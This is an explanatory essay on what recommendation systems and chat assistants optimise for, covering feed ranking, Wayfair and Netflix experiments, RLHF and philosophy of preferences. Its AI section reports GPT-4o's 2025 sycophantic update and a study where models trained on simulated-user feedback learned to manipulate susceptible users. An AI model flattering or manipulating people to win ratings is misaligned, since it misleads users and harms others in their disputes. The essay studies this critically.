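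Suppose people who finish cookery videos tend to rate them highly in surveys, while people who finish celebrity gossip tend to rate it poorly. A model trained on those ratings can learn this difference and use it to predict ratings for viewers who weren't surveyed. Surveying a random sample of users also helps, because a small number of very active users produce most clicks and comments. Random sampling only partly corrects for this, since some people ignore the survey.

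One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. Even such weak predictions can be useful when there are many items to choose from. The best of 100 candidates will typically have a prediction about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the relationship is a straight line, viewers' satisfaction with that candidate should be 0.2 × 2.5, or half a standard deviation, above average. The same model may predict much better for videos of cats than for politics, so a company would have to check each subject separately.

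A company can also influence the answers by choosing the question. Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees have claimed that it chose this question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision. Users' answers may then legitimise a choice the company had already made.

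### Why companies care whether users return

Cunningham and colleagues' review came out of a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants agreed that users are more likely to keep using a platform if it ranks posts by predicted engagement than if it shows them chronologically. Published data support this. When Facebook and Instagram gave people partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Twitter users who had been kept off the ranked feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the companies' normal rankings also use measures of quality and hundreds of other adjustments.

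Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Participants thought that long viewing, effortful actions such as writing a detailed comment, and deliberate actions such as bookmarking a post were generally worth more than quick reactions. They also believed that many quality measures helped, even though higher-quality items often get less engagement. Three company tests suggest why short trials can miss these benefits.

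| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube combines clicks with watch time | Fewer clicks | Better retention |
| YouTube moves "trashy" or tabloid-style videos down | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | Watch time recovers and grows by three months |
| Facebook removes some quality measures for a random group | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity after two years |

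In each case, an engineer relying on a two-week test would probably have made the wrong decision for a company that wants to keep its users. Retention is therefore a better commercial target than clicks. Several platforms said that at least one of the survey answers they predict was also associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

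Satisfaction and well-being are harder to use as targets because most ranking changes barely affect them. A Facebook document described its measures of users' feelings as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A company comparing two versions of a feed can tell within months which one brings more people back, but may never learn which one leaves them happier.

Companies then tend to keep other signals only if they help retention. If asking users what they value keeps them on the platform, the company has a reason to continue asking. If a change helps a man stop watching videos and go to bed at eleven, and he opens the app less often, the company will record the change as a loss. But companies also keep some quality measures to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, or on ethical grounds.

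The evidence for these claims is uneven. The participants knew results that outsiders could never obtain, but the review doesn't identify which company reported each result, and outsiders can't check the unpublished tests. Many of the public figures come from leaked Facebook documents, which are valuable because they record results the company had not planned to publish, but they don't cover all of its experiments. YouTube's figures come from its own accounts of changes it considered successful.

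### Settings that few people change

Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. People may be content with the feed, or they may not know about the controls or may find them too much trouble. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a court case brought by Massachusetts, shows that the number of people using a setting may reveal little about what people prefer. Only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when they had to switch on a setting to do it. When Meta hid the number by default, 35% left it hidden, so about 65% switched it back on. If the two groups were alike, under 1% cared enough to hide the number, 65% cared enough to show it, and around 34% kept whatever Meta had chosen, which leaves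 their preference unknown.

Rarely used controls can still improve a ranking if platforms train a model on the responses, as they do with surveys. In 2022 Facebook used people's clicks on the X that dismisses a post to predict which posts others would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking improved a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10%. Some users report or dismiss posts to make them less visible to everyone else, so platforms limit how much these signals can affect the ranking.

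### Personalised rankings in online shops

Online shops provide a stronger case for ranking by behaviour, partly because researchers can estimate its benefits in money. Economists measure these benefits as consumer surplus, the most a buyer would pay for a product minus its price. Someone who would have paid up to $120 for a chair and gets it for $90 has a surplus of $30.

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) analysed a large randomised experiment at a retailer. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) identifies the retailer as the furniture company Wayfair. Some customers saw the same bestseller-first ranking, while others saw a ranking tailored to them. Those who saw the tailored ranking searched and bought more.

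More purchases don't prove that customers were better off, since the shop could have been promoting its most profitable products. The researchers therefore modelled how people search and choose, and used the model to infer what the ranking was optimised for. The ranking gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, add that the gains were unevenly distributed.

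This estimate assumes that people's choices indicate what products are worth to them. A separate Wayfair experiment partly tests that assumption by tracking what customers did after their purchases arrived. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, followed 9 million consumers from January 2020 to December 2021. Those with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Customers can try a product before deciding whether to return it, so fewer returns are good evidence of a better match. Feeds have no equivalent measure, because users cannot return the time they spend on them.

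Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated welfare with a model of how people search. When the ranking could use only the last seven days of each person's browsing, estimated welfare fell from $25 to $20, and customers who cared most about price lost the most. The value of behavioural data is therefore also relevant to privacy rules that restrict it.

In a field experiment reported in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020), recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer kept two-thirds of it, and customers got the rest through lower prices. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) estimates that rankings built for revenue, number of sales or consumer welfare have fairly similar effects, which suggests less conflict between the interests of shops and customers.

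Rankings could also affect prices. According to *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing*, showing each shopper the best matches first can weaken the incentive for pricing software to offer low prices, because a product then gains less from being cheaper. An experiment that shows both groups the same prices would not detect this effect.

### Netflix with and without recent improvements

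Netflix has tested behaviour-based ranking on almost as many people as Wayfair did, but for a shorter time and with a weaker measure of welfare. It split 8,559,252 subscribers into two groups for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommendation system, while the other received every improvement that engineers released. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of the updated system.

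| Outcome per subscriber | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

Someone who watches two hours a day would watch about 27 seconds more. But Netflix's subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, so the same percentage increase across the whole service would add about 360 million hours.

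Viewing also shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues explain that a system with little information about a title falls back on recommending the most popular ones. A better system can find the people who would prefer something less well known, which benefits those viewers.

The average title played did not become a better match. The share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes and the share that earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly, while other measures of match quality showed no clear change. Subscribers found more titles they liked, but they also watched more that they didn't like. People tend to like the earlier titles they play more than the later ones, so the improved system may have led them to add a few marginal choices.

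Both groups saw rankings based mainly on behaviour, so the experiment can't show how a different objective would have performed. The engineers aimed to increase plays and ratings, which they took as signs that subscribers would stay, and the experiment did not measure whether people's lives went better. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them at Netflix, estimated how much personalisation as a whole contributes to engagement by fitting a model to the viewing of two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix ranked titles by popularity alone, and by 4% if it returned to the main method of ten years ago. The model also predicted fairly well how viewers would switch between titles in a randomised experiment that made some categories more or less prominent. The researchers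 decline to make precise claims about how much users gain.

Aridor and colleagues' model shows why such caution is sensible. A viewer plays a recommended title if

U + b > 0

where U is the title's true value compared with doing something else, and b is a bonus that it gets from being recommended. If U is −0.2 and b is 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the viewer presses play, although the title itself is worth less than the alternative. The bonus may represent the effort of searching that the recommendation saved, in which case the viewer could still come out ahead. If it represents the pull of whatever is on the screen, the viewer loses, and Netflix's records look the same.

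Renewed subscriptions help a little with this problem. People who pay every month have a regular reason to ask whether the service is worth the money, unlike people who reopen a free app. But people also forget to cancel, and a household may keep paying for one series it loves while regretting many other evenings spent watching.

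## AI assistants trained on users' ratings

Netflix's engineers treat a thumbs-up on a film as a sign that the subscriber will stay. Companies that build chat assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, also collect thumbs-up ratings and must decide which signs of approval to maximise. A recommendation system can only choose among existing posts or films, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each user, so training can fit the answer itself to whatever the objective rewards.

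### From a comparison to a trained assistant

A chat assistant starts as a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers. They then commonly use people's judgements to improve it, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.
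2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the logit rule for two options.
3. The assistant answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the man who watches videos until half past twelve asks an assistant whether he has a problem. The assistant could reassure him that everybody needs to unwind, or it could point out that he has complained of being tired and suggest leaving his phone in the kitchen. If 60% of raters prefer the reassurance, its score will be higher by about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

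Training can turn that modest majority into near-certainty. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the assistant's starting behaviour. The ideal result of training is then to give each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/τ)

where a smaller τ means a weaker penalty. If the assistant began by giving the two answers equally often, it will reassure the man 60% of the time when τ is 1, and about 98% of the time when τ is 0.1. The raters were divided, but almost every user would get the reassurance.

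Raters who compare answers are stating a preference, usually quickly and often about an answer to somebody else's question. A thumbs-up is more like a "like" on social media, since users give it when they feel moved to, often straight after reading. Neither shows whether the advice helped, for example whether a user was sleeping better a month later, or what other people affected by the advice think of it.

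*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) puts training AI assistants on ratings in the same category as recommendation systems that maximise engagement. Both rely on preferences that can mix a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. The comparison fits users' thumbs-up ratings better than paid raters' judgements, because a developer can give paid raters time and tell them to check the facts.

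### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that gave users' ratings more influence. OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

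OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. As in a social media feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

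Invented numbers show how this could happen.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The flattering answer ranks first once the thumbs-up signal has more than 40% of the weight. Below that point, giving the signal more weight does not change which answer ranks first. A similar threshold may explain why OpenAI found each of its changes beneficial when it tested them separately.

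Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

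The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training. A model trained to earn these ratings should get more of them even if its answers have not improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. User feedback helped expose the problem, so it does have some value.

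OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The company still finds the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Both could be right, because ratings can help engineers find bad answers even if a model should not be trained to maximise them.

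After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but some people may be happy with a flattering assistant for years.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users who responded well to it and behaved normally with the rest. The models are now old and no real people took part, so the experiment shows that such training can go wrong but not how often it does. If a commercial assistant behaved this way, a trial that measured only average ratings would probably miss it.

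### How flattering answers affect people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first posted the study in October 2025, and *Science* published it in March 2026. They counted an answer as flattery if it affirmed the user's actions, views or self-image, even if it disagreed with what the user wrote. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, replying that they did what was right for them is flattery.

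The researchers first measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. When people responded to general requests for advice, they affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher, but does not make clear whether that means percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where voters had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

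The Decoder describes a Reddit post in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. Of the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. Explicit answers of either kind made up only about 22% of the typical model's responses, so it explicitly approved of roughly one statement in ten.

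Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared flattering answers with critical ones. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which voters had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They then read one reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

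The table shows the effect of flattering answers compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | First imagined dispute experiment (804 people) | Second imagined dispute experiment (801 people) | Chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
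| Rated the answer as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the flattering answers higher, and those answers left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

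Training a model on these ratings would therefore make it more flattering. The ratings also leave out the other person in the dispute, who may never get the apology. Flattering answers were less likely to mention that person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

In the first experiment, whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like did not detectably affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, participants who were told that a person had written the answer trusted it more, but flattery affected their judgement about as much as it affected other participants'. Labelling an answer as coming from an AI system is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

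The experiments did not include a neutral answer, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. The experiments also measured intentions after a single exchange, and people may behave differently once they have calmed down.

In the chats about real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so feeling in the right was not necessarily a bad outcome. A woman who has spent years apologising to a bullying brother, for example, may be better off feeling that way. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, because Reddit's voters had blamed the poster in all of them, but participants had nothing at stake in those.

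### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This allows long conversations that benefit users, but someone still has to decide which conversations do.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section on this commitment in September 2025. In October it added another, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds emotional reliance to the company's standard safety tests for new models. An update in August 2026 gave more detail on how assistants should relate to teenagers and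 handle false premises.

Users can change some of these rules more easily than others. They can easily adjust an assistant's tone, but must explicitly ask it to depart from truthfulness or objectivity. They cannot override the section on real-world ties. OpenAI therefore follows users' stated preferences on many matters but limits them where it expects serious harm, including from some kinds of companionship that a user might sincerely request.

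Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, but a user who has asked to improve their skills may need a different kind of help. Because these preferences are reflective, the model has to infer them. OpenAI's section on real-world ties instead lists particular harms, such as isolation, which are easier to test for but cover fewer cases.

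OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. It says newer models do better on a set of test scenarios, and that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer rules. These results are informative, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the scenarios.

According to its release notes, OpenAI updated one of its models in March 2026, six months after adding the section on users' benefit, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases encourage the user to send another message. OpenAI does not explain how the model came to use them, and training can produce such habits without anyone intending them.

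Developers still use people's immediate preferences to set some features. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that one of its models spends reasoning at some settings, after observing that users prefer faster answers. Users notice a delay at once, but they often can't tell whether a slower answer would have avoided a mistake. OpenAI says it looks for the best balance between speed and quality, and it lets users choose a setting with a longer reasoning time.

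Cheng and colleagues' independent tests covered only older models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Researchers could repeat the tests on each new model, so that the public would not have to rely on developers' assessments of their own models.

### When an assistant second-guesses its user

An assistant can also go wrong by assuming that it knows better than the user. A woman who asks for help with a resignation letter may have been thinking about resigning for a year, and may not want to discuss her pension. OpenAI gives the example of a user who requests a business plan for a tobacco company. It wants the assistant to write the plan without first raising ethical questions about the business.

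OpenAI's reason is that it values people's autonomy. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be making moral judgements for a very large number of people. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI accepted that no single default personality could suit them all. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

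An assistant also knows little about the person it is advising. It usually hears only one side of a quarrel, so it is guessing whichever side it takes. A friend who has watched the quarrel for years is in a much better position to disagree with the user.

These objections count most against assistants that withhold help or steer people without telling them. They count less against candour, because an assistant can tell the man with the videos that they probably explain his tiredness, and he can still carry on watching. Cheng and colleagues point out that people seek advice partly to find their own blind spots. An assistant that flatters someone who wanted a second opinion has not done what they asked.

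Sometimes, though, people want comfort, and their messages may not show whether they do. An assistant can ask, which is harder for a feed to do before every post. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks what a user means by "health" and learns that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They want AI systems to represent people's values and the reasons for them, because a ranking of answers leaves the reasons out. They also criticise relying on written principles such as those in the Model Spec, because developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. They say their own alternative is still mostly theoretical.

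Questions can also influence people, as they seem to have done when a chatbot interviewed people about their ideal feed. Lazar and colleagues propose that an assistant also choose its user's feed, which would give it many more opportunities to shape what that user wants.

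## Which of one person's preferences should count

A recommendation system needs a rule for cases where a user's wishes conflict. Someone watching short videos at half past midnight may want the next clip and also want to be rested at six. Philosophers and economists have defended several such rules. They disagree partly about human psychology and partly about what makes a wish count.

### What people do

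Behaviour is harder to fake than a stated preference. A man can say he values sleep without giving anything up, but if he stays up late on a platform, he loses an hour and a half of sleep. A platform that counts behaviour also doesn't have to judge his tastes. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, sees a similar attraction in the broader view that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. On that view, nobody's tastes rank above anyone else's, so stock car racing is as good as poetry.

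The argument that people show what they prefer by what they give up for it is weaker for most of the behaviour a feed records. Losing ninety minutes of sleep is a real sacrifice, but someone who pauses on a post gives up almost nothing.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 and 1977 that people's choices do not reveal their motives. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a smoker. Someone who sees her light a cigarette cannot tell whether she is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that we also need other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

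Brown then imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. Or the second video may only have caught his eye, and he may have no preference between the two, prefer the one he skipped, or consider both a waste of time. He may have hated it and kept watching anyway, or his wife may have started talking to him. Showing him more videos like it is clearly right only if he enjoyed it.

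Someone who defends relying on behaviour can drop the claim about motives and argue that adults are entitled to have their choices respected, just as officials count votes without asking voters for their reasons. That is a good argument against locking the man out of the app. But a platform that uses tonight's viewing to pick tomorrow's clips is treating the viewing as evidence of what he wants, so Sen's objection applies again.

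Choices also depend on how someone has arranged the options. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, in which customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The cafeteria's director, like the designer of a feed, cannot simply give people what they would choose on their own, because she has to arrange the options somehow and the arrangement affects what they choose.

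### What people would want on reflection

Sunstein and Thaler think a cafeteria director should arrange the food to make customers better off. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they add that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Some philosophers similarly count the preferences a person would have after vividly imagining the alternatives, learning all the facts and reasoning without mistakes.

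This standard deals well with wishes that seem to work against the person who has them. Philips describes severely depressed people who want above all to stay in bed and may not even want treatment for an illness. Others avoid joy because they feel unworthy of it. Such people do not seem better off simply because they get what they want. An idealised preference explains why, without appealing to anyone else's ideals.

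Philips objects that nobody actually has hypothetical preferences. A child in a remote village in New Guinea might prefer life on a ranch in Montana if she knew all about it, but she has never heard of Montana or of ranches. If she ended up there and thrived, she would be better off, but no wish of hers would have been satisfied. A defender can reply that the idealised preference only has to show what would be good for her. This answers the objection but turns the standard into a claim about her welfare.

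The objection is less troubling for the man with the videos, because he already knows what sleep is like. The more practical problem is that his platform is supposed to follow the choice he would make with unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. It can never observe that choice, because nobody has both.

### Choices made in sound conditions

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2007 and 2009 that uses only choices people have really made. As Infante and colleagues explain it, the method separates the objects on offer from the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter for judging what is better. In the cafeteria, the dishes are the objects and their positions are ancillary conditions. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

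1. Collect a person's choices between the same objects under different conditions.
2. Rank one object above another if the person prefers it whatever the conditions.
3. Leave the pair unranked if the choice changes with the conditions.
4. To settle more pairs, discard choices made under suspect conditions, meaning those that impair people's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intend, and compare again.

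Suppose the man chooses what he will do at half past twelve, sometimes at six in the evening and sometimes on the spot.

| Options for 00:30 | His choice at 6 p.m. | His choice at 00:30 | Ranking if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode or short clips | Episode | Episode | Episode is better |
| Bed or short clips | Bed | Clips | None |
| Bed or comedy episode | Bed | Episode | None |

If the analyst discards the choices made at midnight, going to bed ranks first and watching clips ranks last. If the analyst discards the evening choices instead, watching the episode ranks first and going to bed ranks last. Both rankings come from the same data, so someone must decide which conditions make choices unsound.

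Choices made in advance can be distorted too, not only the midnight choices that most people would distrust. In a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A man planning his night after a pleasant dinner might similarly underestimate how much he will need to unwind.

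Edelman and colleagues conclude that the method depends on outside judgements about human flourishing and authenticity. Defenders can reply that some of these judgements are easy. Infante and colleagues themselves describe energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest, though nobody doubts that they would rather pay less. Similarly, a platform could safely ignore clicks on a video whose thumbnail shows something the video does not contain. But no comparably clear fact determines when the man should go to bed.

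### Whether a consistent self lies beneath the mistakes

Sunstein and Thaler's test assumes that once we remove a person's mistakes, a consistent set of preferences remains. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification". They argue that it treats people as if each had an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and that we have no general reason to expect these consistent preferences to exist. Their objection is more basic than those of other critics, who say that hidden preferences are hard to discover or that acting on them fails to respect people's autonomy.

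People can be inconsistent even when neither choice is clearly wrong. In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that does not show which price is the mistake.

Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria puts at the front. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. This does not tell him how much weight to give health against pleasure, and his values may not settle it either. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. He can act on it without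 making an error in reasoning or failing to control himself, because he has not concluded that the other option is better. Even a perfect reasoner could therefore choose differently when the food is rearranged.

One reply is that the inner agent is the slow, deliberate System 2. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 evolved later than the automatic System 1 and may mainly help it with difficult problems. System 2 need not be able to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

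Another reply, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say he prefers fruit without imagining a rational agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by supposing that Joe also cares about small pleasures and thinks life should leave room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which attitude reflects his real self does not help, because his answer may also depend on the situation he is in when asked.

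A defender might also insist that a rational person must have a settled ranking. The SuperReasoner could then invent one for Joe, but this would not show that he already had it.

The argument succeeds against the assumption that a hidden preference always exists, but one may still exist in some cases. In the cafeteria example, Infante and colleagues stipulate that the SuperReasoner's values leave the question open, and they do not estimate how often real conflicts are like that. They also accept that a model with a far-sighted self and an impulsive one may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit.

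That exception suggests that a platform should find out whether the man has tried to use the app less. If he has set time limits, and deleted the app only to reinstall it a week later, he is struggling against something, as many participants in the experiments on phone use seemed to be. If he only complains about his use, he may be more like Joe at the mirror.

### Whether serving the planning self is paternalism

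In Anwar and colleagues' model, the platform optimises for what users really want and guards against what merely tempts them. The researchers compare this with Sunstein and Thaler's "libertarian paternalism", which guides people towards better choices but leaves them free to refuse. They argue that the choice of objective is not really paternalistic, because a user has two selves and every system has to serve one of them. They add that users offered a choice at the outset would always pick the system that serves their real goals, because the self with those goals would make the choice.

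Ranking by engagement is not neutral either, but the prediction that users would choose something else assumes that the platform asks them when they are planning ahead. A person who would reject engagement on a sign-up screen on a Sunday afternoon might well choose it if asked at half past twelve at night.

The claim also depends on whether the midnight wish is a mistake. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a toddler's chocolate is openly paternalistic, because the child really wants something pleasant and is making no error. Helping someone who has misread a tariff is different because it corrects an error. If the man's wish for another clip is like the child's wish for chocolate, a system that works against it is closer to the parent than to someone correcting a mistake.

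How a platform steers people matters as well as the goal it serves. Hausman and Welch define autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and choices. They see something paternalistic in using people's psychological weaknesses to steer them, even for their own benefit. A platform that hides tempting clips from the man without telling him bypasses his judgement in this way, although it may serve one of his goals.

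Anwar and colleagues' defence is therefore convincing when someone has chosen such a system knowing how it works and can leave it. They mention offering that choice only as a possibility. The defence is much weaker when a platform makes the system everyone's default and infers their goals from ratings.

### Desires that people want to have

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at which desires people endorse in themselves. Wanting another clip is a first-order desire, and wishing not to want it is a second-order desire, or meta-preference. As Brown explains, Frankfurt thought that people whose actions follow the desires they endorse have a will of their own, while an unwilling addict is a "passive bystander".

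This explains how the nurse and the man can differ even though their viewing records are identical. She is happy to be someone who relaxes by watching videos late at night, and he may not be.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that recommendation systems should learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

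| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having that preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having that preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a guilty pleasure. Exercise is a guilty hatred for someone who dislikes it but wishes they liked it. A system that learns only from behaviour treats guilty pleasures the same as pleasures people are glad to have, and it may never help anyone overcome a guilty hatred. For example, if someone dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, a restaurant app that learned only from their orders would not recommend mushrooms.

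Ashton and Franklin also criticise the penalty that Carroll and colleagues place on changes in taste that would not have happened with random recommendations. Some users welcome the changes a feed causes, and only their meta-preferences can show which changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something likely to change a user's preferences, if it could predict the effect. It could also let users see and correct what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals.

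Knowing whether someone endorses a preference does not always show what a platform should do. Ashton and Franklin note that someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. A man might call the videos he watches trash and still be sorry if he stopped enjoying them, so a platform would need to ask both what he thinks of the videos and whether he wants to keep enjoying them.

A platform could also manipulate which preferences a person endorses. If it persuaded the man that late-night scrolling was healthy "me time", he would stop feeling guilty about it and the platform could carry on as before. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this danger and say nobody knows how easy such manipulation would be. They expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Joe's case is a reason to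 doubt this, because his idea of his true self might also change between the cafeteria and the mirror.

Brown's account partly addresses manipulation, because he holds that people also need to understand themselves. In one of his invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative, so she limits contact with her relatives. But the system may have picked the posts because of her neighbourhood. If the system had shown her this reason, she would not have based a decision about her family on a false belief.

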